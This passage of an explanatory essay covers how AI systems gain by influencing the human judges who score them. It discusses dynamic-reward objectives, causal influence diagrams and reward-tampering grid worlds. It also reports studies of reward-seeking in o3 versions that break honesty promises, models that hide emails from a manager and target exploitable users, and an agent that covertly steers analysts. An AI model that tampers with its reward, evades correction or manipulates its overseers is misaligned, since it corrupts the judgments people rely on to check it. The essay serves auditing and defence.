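An engineer could treat θ as part of the world and make it an input to a single reward function, but would still have to decide what that function returns when Bob's opinions before and after a step differ. Using his current opinion each time gives the table above.

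Defenders of step-by-step scoring can say that if converted Bob really is that happy, converting him was right. According to the paper, this assumes that we can add up a person's scores over time and compare them between different states of mind. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Perhaps ordinary Bob should have scored conspiracy theories low enough to outweigh all the later gains, but converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

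### Eight possible answers

The paper compares eight objectives, which differ in whose scores they use. The table restates them for a panel of judges. The last column gives the best policy for Bob, assuming he starts in his ordinary state of mind and there are at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose verdict counts | Main weakness | Bob's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The judges as they are at each step | Changing the judges pays if enough steps remain | Shows conspiracy theories |
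| Final reward | The judges as they are at the end, applied to every step | Earlier objections count for nothing | Shows conspiracy theories |
| Initial reward | The judges as they were at the start | Lock-in of their starting standards | Does nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The judges as they would have become without the system | Gives up improvements the system could have helped with | Does nothing |
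| Constrained real-time reward | The judges at each step, if the system leaves their development as it would have been without it | May allow little more than inaction | Does nothing |
| Myopic reward | The judges as they are now, about the next step only | Some influence pays at once, and the system can't plan ahead | Does nothing |
| Privileged reward | The judges in one chosen state of mind | Somebody has to choose it | Depends on the choice |
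| Unambiguous desirability | Every state of mind the judges could reach | May allow only inaction | Does nothing |

Developers often choose one of these without saying so. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time uses something close to real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Standard chatbot training is closer to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

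The paper has a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, including when she is tired. Under the five of the eight objectives that keep the AI from converting Bob to conspiracy theories, the trainer leaves Diana on the sofa. The AI would convert Bob under the two objectives that get Diana exercising, so the fact that an objective protects Bob isn't enough reason to pick it.

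Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No general rule based only on the states, actions, transitions and scores can do both, because the two cases are the same problem in the model. One objection is that the model must be leaving out whatever makes the cases different, and a designer should add it. According to the paper, this is part of the explanation, but designers probably couldn't elicit and record every such detail for a system that works in many settings. A designer with a narrower task has a better chance. For example, someone writing a harm predicate for a dam can specify that a verdict from residents who have read the engineers' log overrides one from residents who haven't.

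### Requiring every state of mind to agree

Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious answer in the table. It doesn't require anybody to decide which influence is acceptable. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, with every step scored by θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. In other words, no state of mind the person could reach would rate the policy worse than having no system at all. Inaction always passes this test, because it is exactly as good as itself. To avoid settling for inaction when something better is available, the full objective also requires Pareto efficiency. This means that no other policy that passes is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one.

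For a harm predicate, the equivalent test would be that the system's policy is no more likely to cause harm than inaction, whichever reachable state of the judges is used to decide what counts as harm. If a designer dropped this comparison and counted an outcome as harmful whenever the judges would call it harmful in at least one reachable state of mind, even doing nothing could fail, since converted Bob hates it when the system does nothing.

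The next table applies the test to Bob over three steps. Each column uses the scores of one version of Bob at every step, whatever state he is actually in.

| What the system does | Ordinary Bob's total | Converted Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 |
| Shows conspiracy theories once | −80 | −100 |
| Shows them three times | −300 | 300 |

Converted Bob would welcome any showing, but ordinary Bob rates every showing below doing nothing. Even a 1% chance of a single showing lowers ordinary Bob's expected total from 30 to 28.9, so the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

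This is the right result for Bob, but the rule can also block good actions. Suppose the system could label false stories. Ordinary Bob would like the labels, but converted Bob would hate them even more than being shown nothing, so the rule blocks them. The system may never convert Bob, but converted Bob's objection still counts because the system could convert him. A more persuasive system could put Bob in more states of mind, and an objection in any one of them would be enough to block an action. The designer could ignore objections from states of mind that only manipulation would produce, but would then have to define manipulation, which the rule was meant to avoid.

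Passing the test doesn't make an influence harmless, either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, and he always falls one unit short of his target. An AI system can raise his target to three or four by making him anxious about dehydration. Under the rule, the system raises it to three instead of doing nothing, because he will then drink two. The paper marks this result as hard to assess.

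The designer also has to define inaction. For a system that already runs a dam, it could mean leaving the gates where they are, returning control to the engineers or following last year's schedule, and each of these floods different fields. In its discussion of clickbait, the paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction and calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. It also says that inaction may be the only policy that passes in many settings, and suggests that developers might then reconsider whether to build the system.

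### Telling a legitimate change of mind from an illegitimate one

Verdicts sometimes change because people learn facts, as when the home-care panel saw the hospital's test of the sensors. These changes are the easiest to handle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe systems that aim at informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more or had thought harder.

But people's values also change in ways that leave them no better informed. Values can drift, and people can take up a new way of life or adapt to bad conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two options. Following people's current preferences gives a system a reason to shift them, and combining past, present and future preferences requires weights that nobody knows how to set. The remaining option is to decide which changes are legitimate.

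Ammann (2023), in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, proposes judging a change in someone's values by how it happened rather than by whether the new values are good. On this account, a change is illegitimate if the person lacked the ability to direct it and correct its course, or if something seriously impeded that ability. For example, a judge who suspects that she undervalues farmland might spend a summer working on a farm, free to leave at any time, and come back with a stricter view of floods. Another judge might reach the same view because a system that controls his news feed has shown him drowned cattle every morning for a year. Only the first judge directed the change, and an auditor could check some of the evidence for this, such as whether the judges knew what the system was doing and whether they had other sources of news.

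But many acceptable changes fail the test. A judge who watches rescuers pull a child from floodwater may never again accept such a flood. She didn't choose to change her mind and perhaps couldn't change it back, but few people would remove her from the panel. Some changes that should fail the test can also pass it. A system might first get the judges eager to take a course that will make them more lenient, and every later step would be voluntary.

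An auditor can't rely on the direction of a change either. Ammann expects systems that predict people to push them towards simpler and more predictable values. For example, an assistant might narrow someone's taste in food until they always order a burger and fries. A reader commenting on the essay replies that this needn't happen, because many recommender systems only choose the next item to show, and clickbait may get a click now while making the user harder to predict later.

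The same comment's more serious objection is that even a developer with good intentions wouldn't know how to specify exactly which changes are legitimate. If training rewards long-term results under an imperfect rule, the system can learn to cause changes that the rule wrongly permits. The comment suggests the natural-shifts objective as a partial remedy.

People can write usable criteria for particular cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with language models can disempower users, includes instructions for recognising when an AI has distorted someone's value judgments. A change doesn't count as distortion if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. Regret about an action doesn't count if the action just turned out badly, and confusion about values doesn't count if it began outside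 the conversation. These instructions should help to find people who feel that their new values aren't their own. They are less likely to identify manipulation that fully succeeds, because Bob, once converted, could also feel that his new beliefs are his own.

*Constructive Alignment* builds directly on the dynamic-reward model. It criticises unambiguous desirability for leading to inaction, and accepts that AI systems will influence people. It separates beliefs from preferences, and the system's actions from the way designers present them, so an auditor can ask which of these caused a change. It then limits how far the system may shift people's preferences and beliefs. It also caps how far a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values may conflict with each other over time, and how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back from their final state of mind.

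A thoroughly converted Bob could satisfy the constraints on conflict and dissatisfaction, because he has no inner conflict and looks back on his conversion with gratitude. Only the limit on the size of the shift would protect him. Somebody has to choose that limit, and one strict enough to protect Bob may also stop Diana's trainer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding an AI system to standards for its role, agreed on by the people it affects, rather than to anyone's preferences. The standards for a system that reports to judges could resemble those for an expert witness. They might require it to disclose evidence against its own plan and forbid it to contact judges privately. A verifier could check compliance with such rules without deciding whose values are right. But a broad role still requires judgments about values. The ideal assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe lets people's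 values change in "normatively acceptable" ways and avoids manipulating them, so somebody has to tell the two apart. Narrower rules are easier to check but won't cover forms of manipulation that nobody anticipated.

A designer can still make progress by listing changes of mind to accept, such as those that follow from independently checked facts, and changes to reject, such as those that follow from hidden contact with the system. For everything else, a cautious rule would count an outcome as harmful if it was judged harmful either before or after the change of mind. This gives a veto to two known states of mind instead of every reachable one. The rule would protect Bob, but it would also stop Diana's trainer and let a prejudice block an outcome even after the person had given it up.

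### Questions for a written definition

A reviewer who receives a definition of harm that relies on judges should be able to answer these questions from the text alone:

- Does the verdict define harm, or is it evidence? If it is evidence, how often does the designer assume the judges are wrong, and does that figure still hold after they have dealt with the system?
- Who are the judges, who can replace them, and how many of them must agree before an outcome counts as harmful?
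- What exactly do the judges have to answer? "Would you mind this?" and "Does this harm anyone?" can get different answers from the same person.
- When do they answer? If a model predicts their verdict, does it predict what they would say today or what they will say after the system has acted?
- What do they read beforehand, and did the system write or select any of it?
- Does the definition use the judges as they actually become, or as they would have been if the system had done nothing? If the latter, what does "nothing" mean for this system?
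- If an earlier and a later verdict disagree, which one counts? Would the answer still seem right if the judges had changed their minds for the better, or for the worse?
- Can the designer name one useful action that the definition permits? If not, the guarantee may hold only because the system can't do anything.

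## Checking whether the system gains by influencing the judges

A definition of harm can settle who judges, when and on what evidence, and the system may still do better by changing the judges. If changing their state of mind or their situation would help it score higher, the system has an influence incentive. A designer can start checking for one before building anything:

1. Write down what the system chooses and what determines its score, including any test that its choices must pass.
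2. List everything about the judges that could change a verdict, such as their beliefs, standards, workload and membership.
3. Draw an arrow from each item to every other item that it can directly affect.
4. Follow the arrows from the system's choice to its score, and mark every route that changes the judges on the way.
5. Estimate what each marked route is worth to the system.
6. Test the finished system, because training can produce behaviour that the drawing doesn't predict.

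### Following the arrows

Steps 1 to 3 produce a causal influence diagram. It has square decision nodes for the system's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes for its score and round chance nodes for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision node shows what the system can observe when it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a node for each moment. For example, a panel in January and the same panel in December are separate chance nodes.

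*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a rule for diagrams with a single decision. The system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. The paper applies the rule to a recommender that earns points for clicks. The opinions a user starts with affect the clicks, but the recommender can't change them, so it has no incentive to try. It may have an incentive to influence the opinions the user holds after reading the recommended posts, because those opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks.

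A diagram can rule out an influence incentive, if its arrows are right, but it can't show that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. Suppose every plan open to the home-care system resembled plan A, which the panel calls harmful with probability 4% whatever it has read. The diagram would still contain a path from the plan through the panel to the score, but the system would gain nothing by influencing the panel.

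### The home-care panel as a diagram

The home-care system has one decision node, the plan, which includes the reports and meetings that come with it. To put the 5% test into the diagram, let the score equal the savings if the plan passes and 0 if it fails. The test uses a forecast of the panel's later verdict, and an accurate forecast depends on the plan through the same arrows as the verdict itself. These are the main paths:

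| Path from plan to score | Example | Does the city want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan → savings → score | Shorter driving routes | Yes |
| Plan → clients' condition → verdict → score | Fewer missed meals | Yes |
| Plan → clients' condition → hospital's findings → panel's beliefs → verdict → score | Sensors bring nurses sooner, and the hospital reports it | Yes |
| Plan → monthly reports → panel's beliefs or standards → verdict → score | Falls appear only in an appendix | No |
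| Plan → panel's workload → verdict → score | 300 cases on a Friday afternoon | No |
| Plan → panel's membership → verdict → score | Three districts replace one panel | No |

The last four paths change the panel, and the city wants one of them. The rule about paths does not distinguish between them, so someone still has to decide which are acceptable. Today's panel has formed its view before the system acts, so no arrow can run from the plan to that view. Using today's verdict therefore removes all four paths, and it blocks plan C for the same reason.

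Step 5 needs numbers. *Agent Incentives* defines an incentive to control a variable *X* by comparing two expected scores. There is an incentive if, for every best policy π*, some decision *d* gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

Here *U* is the score and pa^D is the information the system has when it decides. *U* with subscript *X_d* is the score the system would get if it followed π* but *X* turned out as it would have after decision *d*.

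Under the later verdict, the best plan is B, which scores 25. We then keep plan B but replace its panel with the one the city would have had under plan A. That panel hasn't read a year of plan B's reports, so we assume it still thinks as it does today. It would call plan B harmful with probability 60%, so the plan would fail and the score would fall from 25 to 0. The system therefore has an influence incentive.

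The system's incentive to influence the panel is smaller than those figures suggest. If the reports had no effect on the panel, the system could switch to plan C and still score 18, so it gains 7 by making the panel more lenient. A designer could shrink that gain by finding better honest plans for the system.

### Two kinds of reward tampering

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues study systems that raise their scores by interfering with the scoring. A system can tamper with the reward function by editing the program that calculates the score. It can also improperly influence the human feedback from which the reward function is learned, which is called feedback tampering. In input tampering, the system leaves the reward function alone and corrupts the information that goes into it. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver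 report that it has arrived, and stops driving. A system that exploits a badly written rule without changing the rule or its inputs isn't tampering in this sense.

The rocks-and-diamonds grid world, which also illustrated direct learning, contains a small example of each kind. The agent pushes objects into a goal area by walking into them. Its reward program has one setting for diamonds and one for rocks, each either +1 or −1, and pays at every step

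$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

The correct settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with them reversed. Each setting has its own square on the grid and flips when the agent steps there. If the agent visits the user's square, both settings become correct. With one diamond and one rock to move, the agent has these options:

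| What the agent does first | Diamond setting | Rock setting | What it then pushes into the goal | Its score per step | Score by the correct settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and both settings | −1 | +1 | The rock | 1 | −1 |
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and flips the diamond setting | +1 | +1 | Both | 2 | 0 |

The agent that scores highest has edited the reward program and also avoided the user's correction. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the correction as tampering, even if the agent leaves both settings alone and only walks around the user. The home-care system could do something similar by keeping complaints from reaching the panel.

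The input tampering example uses a different grid. The rule now correctly rewards diamonds, but it counts only those that appear in the agent's view of the goal area, and the agent sees only four squares at a time. One square on the grid adds a fake diamond to that view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent visits that square four times, walks to the goal area and gets points for four diamonds that don't exist.

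### A judge has no known correct setting

Selective framing is closest to input tampering, because Plan B's reports change what the panel knows about falls and may leave its standards unchanged. Everitt and colleagues test for input tampering by looking at the link between the input and the facts that matter for the task, since a camera records accurately even when an agent holds a picture in front of it. By that test, the reports can be tampering even if every figure in them is correct, because they weaken the link between how often clients fall and how often the panel thinks they do.

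If a system falsely convinces the panel that falls rarely cause injuries, it has tampered with an input. If it convinces the panel that injuries matter less than money, it has changed the standard, which is closer to tampering with the reward function. If a model is also learning from the panel's verdicts, such persuasion is feedback tampering.

Changes in the judges' circumstances fit the comparison less well. Replacing panel members resembles replacing the reward program. But a panel with 300 cases to decide on a Friday afternoon may have accurate papers and unchanged standards, yet not apply those standards carefully.

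The comparison has two deeper problems. First, a program keeps its rule separate from its inputs, whereas a person who reads a year of reports may come away with both new beliefs and a new sense of what is normal. Second, the grid world has correct settings that everyone knows. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as influence that breaks the conditions under which the designer expects the reward function to end up correct. One such condition is that the agent doesn't walk around the user. A city can write similar conditions for a panel, for example that the system never contacts members privately or changes who sits on it. An auditor could check those conditions but couldn't tell from them whether a panel that has gradually come to tolerate falls has learned something or gone wrong.

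### Influence compared with what?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* offers a definition that doesn't need a correct setting. It compares how people develop under a policy π with how they would develop under the inaction policy. The policy π influences them if

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

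where θ_t is a person's state of mind at step *t* and *H* is the number of steps. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences people in this sense.

This definition catches cases that a diagram doesn't. Suppose a recommender's only objective is to be as random as possible, and random posts happen to change its users' opinions. The recommender gains nothing from changing them, so *Agent Incentives* finds no incentive. The broader definition does find one, because succeeding at the objective still changes users' opinions. It is the safer test for someone relying on a panel, since a panel that becomes lenient by accident gives the same verdicts as one that the system made lenient for gain.

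The definition also counts every difference from inaction as influence, even a small or welcome one. For example, Plan C counts as influencing the panel because the hospital would have had nothing to test without the sensors.

Inaction is as hard to define for the home-care panel as it was for the dam. It could mean last year's visits with no reports, or last year's visits with reports from the city's own staff. Under the second definition, if the staff had always put falls in an appendix, a panel that had read their reports for years would count as uninfluenced. Once the system has been running for years, nobody can observe how the panel would have developed without it. The city could keep a second panel that never deals with the system, but the system could still influence its members indirectly, through their neighbours and the local news. The paper accepts that inaction can be difficult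 to define, and recommends more caution about influence when it is.

### How far ahead the system plans

A system's planning horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its score. Lengthening the horizon can affect influence incentives in three ways, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible, such as plan B's year of reports.
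- It gives influence more time to pay off, as when converting Bob to conspiracy theories becomes worthwhile only from the third step.
- It can reveal costs that a shorter horizon hides, which may make influence less attractive.

The paper proves a theorem about the second effect. It assumes that the person has two possible states of mind, that actions have certain results, and that the system can bring about a change from the first state to the second that nobody can undo. The system scores each step by the person's opinion at that step. Let *r̄* be the long-run average score per step. If

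$$\bar{r}_{\text{changed}} - \bar{r}_{\text{unchanged}} > \varepsilon$$

for some positive ε, then over a long enough horizon every best policy changes the person. The unchanged average has to be the best that the system could achieve without ever causing the change.

This is because the system loses a limited number of points by causing the change, while its gain from the change keeps growing. Suppose a panel would give the system 10 points a month as it is and 12 after a change, and that causing the change loses the system 60 points once. The system breaks even after 30 months and comes out ahead after that. Real judges can often change back, and the theorem doesn't cover judges who can. It doesn't cover Bob either, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing, but the system still gains by converting him.

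Keeping horizons short, as the theorem might suggest, can also lead to unwanted influence. The paper's example is clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now, but the disappointed user then trusts the recommender less and enjoys later recommendations less. A system that counts only the next click shows clickbait to any user who still trusts it, while one that plans further ahead takes the lost trust into account and shows ordinary news. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon can introduce another kind of influence, because it gives a recommender time to make users addicted.

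There may be no single horizon beyond which the system always gains from influence. In one case the paper constructs, the system can change a person and earn 1 point at every step, or leave the person alone and earn a fraction of a point (say 0.5), then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Changing the person earns more over three steps (3 against 2.5), less over four (4 against 4.5) and more again over five. In another case, the system gains from influence only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Real systems are unlikely to be this erratic, but an auditor should run the check at the horizon the system actually uses, because a short pilot could miss the incentive completely.

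### What a diagram can miss

A diagram can rule out an incentive only if it has every arrow it should. In the recommender example, *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions from the diagram. But if the model learned from people whose earlier reading had already influenced them, its predictions include the effects of that influence, and the diagram has no arrow for it. The home-care designers could just as easily forget that panel members' parents are clients, and that a plan might treat those parents especially well.

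Language models might help draw these diagrams. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has agents draw a causal influence diagram of their own task before acting and refine it as they go. An agent may notice a way to influence the panel that its designers overlooked. But it would be unwise to let the system under review draw the only diagram, because any arrow it left out would count in its favour.

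Diagrams also go out of date when the system changes. If the home-care system gets access to email halfway through the year, it may have a new route to the panel that isn't in the diagram.

Even a complete diagram shows only what the best policy would gain. A real system may be too weak to find that policy, or may have learned to pursue something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an incentive, which depends on what optimal policies would gain, from an intention, which depends on why an agent chose its policy. Nobody can determine a trained language model's intention from a diagram of its design.

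### Testing language models

Asking a model about its preferences gives a developer only weak evidence of how it will treat the panel. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences that language models report also motivate them. They offered models things the models had claimed to value in return for good essays, translations and other writing, and had independent AI judges rate the results blind. They concluded that consistent stated preferences are not evidence that those preferences work as incentives.

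In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

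The test used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model became much more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded as training went on.

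The documents need to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with somebody else's. If they mentioned only that the grader likes a certain coding style, a helpful model might infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

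Reading a model's reasoning would be simpler but less reliable. In a related set of tests, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Stating the grader's preference openly can lead models to recognise the set-up as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised this in one transcript and sided with the user.

A city could adapt the method to its panel. One copy of the home-care system would learn that the panel rewards reassuring reports. Another would learn that the panel rewards frank reports, although the city's managers prefer reassuring ones. If each copy's reports shift toward what it learned the panel rewards, the system is writing them to get a good verdict. That wouldn't prove that it is trying to change the panel, since a system that improves care to earn a good verdict also responds to what the panel wants. The auditor would have to check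 whether the change is in the care or in how the reports describe it.

A system that behaves well in a standard test could still mislead the home-care panel, because how much a model manipulates can depend on the task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, varying the reward for success, whether the instructions allowed manipulation, and how far success depended on it. The models' rankings by how much they manipulated were almost unrelated from one setting to another, with an average correlation of 0.055 across the first five settings. For example, the most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

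Raising the reward was often the wrong way to provoke manipulation. It had the largest effect in bargaining, where models were penalized for lying about their valuations. When models sold products, their honesty depended far more on how defective the product was than on the reward. The home-care reports are more like sales, so an auditor should test the system with plans that cause many falls as well as plans that save a lot of money.

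One of the settings closely resembles hiding falls from the panel. In it, models sorted a manager's email after learning from a hidden instruction that messages on a certain topic would count against their performance. When the instructions permitted manipulation, four of the six models kept those messages from the manager much more often than other messages. Claude hardly ever did so under any instructions.

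An auditor also has to test enough different people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on ratings from users, only some of whom would reward harmful answers. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from earlier parts of the conversation and behaved harmfully only with them. This would barely change an average over all users. If one potential judge in fifty is this easy to exploit, a test with 50 randomly chosen people has a 36% chance of including no such judge, and the auditor would need 149 people to bring that chance below 5%.

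## Measuring how far AI systems move human judgment

An influence incentive is dangerous only if the system can change the judges' minds. In the fictional home-care example, a year of reports lowered the probability of a "harmful" verdict from 60% to 3%. Researchers have measured how much real people's opinions change after talking with an AI, and their results range from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

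### One persuasive conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people compared with that group.

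| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

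The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants hardly noticed inaccuracies, since the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. A city could therefore try limiting the length of a system's reports, but it shouldn't expect its panel to notice which claims are wrong.

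When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In earlier experiments with voters, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Fading protects a panel less if it receives a new report every month, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI add up.

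The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), however, found no such effect when people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person gave no more or less than those who discussed it with nobody. In that experiment the stakes were higher, and the conversations were not attempts to raise money. It was also much smaller. With about 150 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least about a third of a standard deviation.

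### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

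The smaller effect could easily be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 0.085 standard deviations between any two, or less if the analysis adjusts for people's earlier views. But the experiment was large enough to rule out a covert effect near 0.36 standard deviations.

Secrecy itself probably doesn't explain the gap. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Telling some participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change the effect. The only variation that clearly weakened the effect was stopping the AI from using facts.

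A more likely explanation is that people heard more argument in the open conversation. Few people regularly discuss one particular economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version may have had few chances to argue, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. The open conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, when the effect of any earlier covert arguments could have faded.

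Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world. But members of a harm panel, unlike voters, have to read the system's reports as part of their job, so the large effects found in studies may be the better guide to what a report can do.

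An AI system may persuade people without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people's opinions shifted after spoken conversations with an AI even when the researchers had not told it to argue for anything.

### Advice on moral questions and predictions

A verdict on harm is partly a moral judgment, so experiments on moral advice come closer to a panel's work. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as one in which someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

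In the first of three experiments, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

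In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, talked with an AI, read its advice and answered again. For some of them, the AI had earlier given absurd advice, such as fixing a group project with daily interpretive dance. These participants trusted it much less, but its advice on the dilemma moved their answers no less than it moved the others'. Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points in either direction. Some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency, since there was no comparison group that answered twice without advice. The directional results are clearer. Among people whose AI had been sensible, unselfish advice moved answers 6 points towards the unselfish option, and selfish advice moved them 18 points towards the selfish one.

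In the third experiment, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, ridiculous reasons or no reasons. One of the ridiculous reasons was that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. Advice with no reasons, padded with a restatement of the dilemma, moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Advice with good reasons did not work detectably better, and advice with ridiculous reasons moved answers about 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice as long as it seems good enough.

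*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) studied 6,896 people in 12 countries and also found that they tended to move towards an AI's moral advice even though they trusted human advisers more.

Facts were essential in *Just the Facts* but not in these results, possibly because people who believe a conspiracy theory may never have heard the evidence against it, whereas the laptop dilemma already contains every fact the reader needs. A home-care panel could be influenced in both ways, since it learns about falls from the reports and may also defer to whatever they recommend. Requiring the system to give reasons wouldn't prevent that deference. The city could instead let the system report facts but forbid it to recommend a verdict.

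Explanations can also make people follow an AI more often without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a written explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly, even though participants learned the correct answer after every case. A harm panel never gets such an answer, so it has less chance to learn when to distrust the system.

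### Whether experts and panels resist better

Most of these participants were ordinary people recruited online. A city would choose its judges more carefully, train them and let them discuss each case.

Professional training may not protect people from an AI system's influence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts used an AI coding agent to estimate whether a fictional advice programme for farms worked, and then recommended whether to expand it. The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. The agent had hidden instructions to favour a randomly picked option for each choice, but to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

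According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything switched in 60% of cases when it argued for the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of analysts used at least one of the agent's arguments to justify their choices, but only 15% mentioned that it came from an AI.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more on the numerical results and a threshold set for the programme. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it did not. With only about 25 analysts in each group, this difference could be due to chance. A clear threshold could plausibly protect a panel too, because it leaves fewer choices open to argument.

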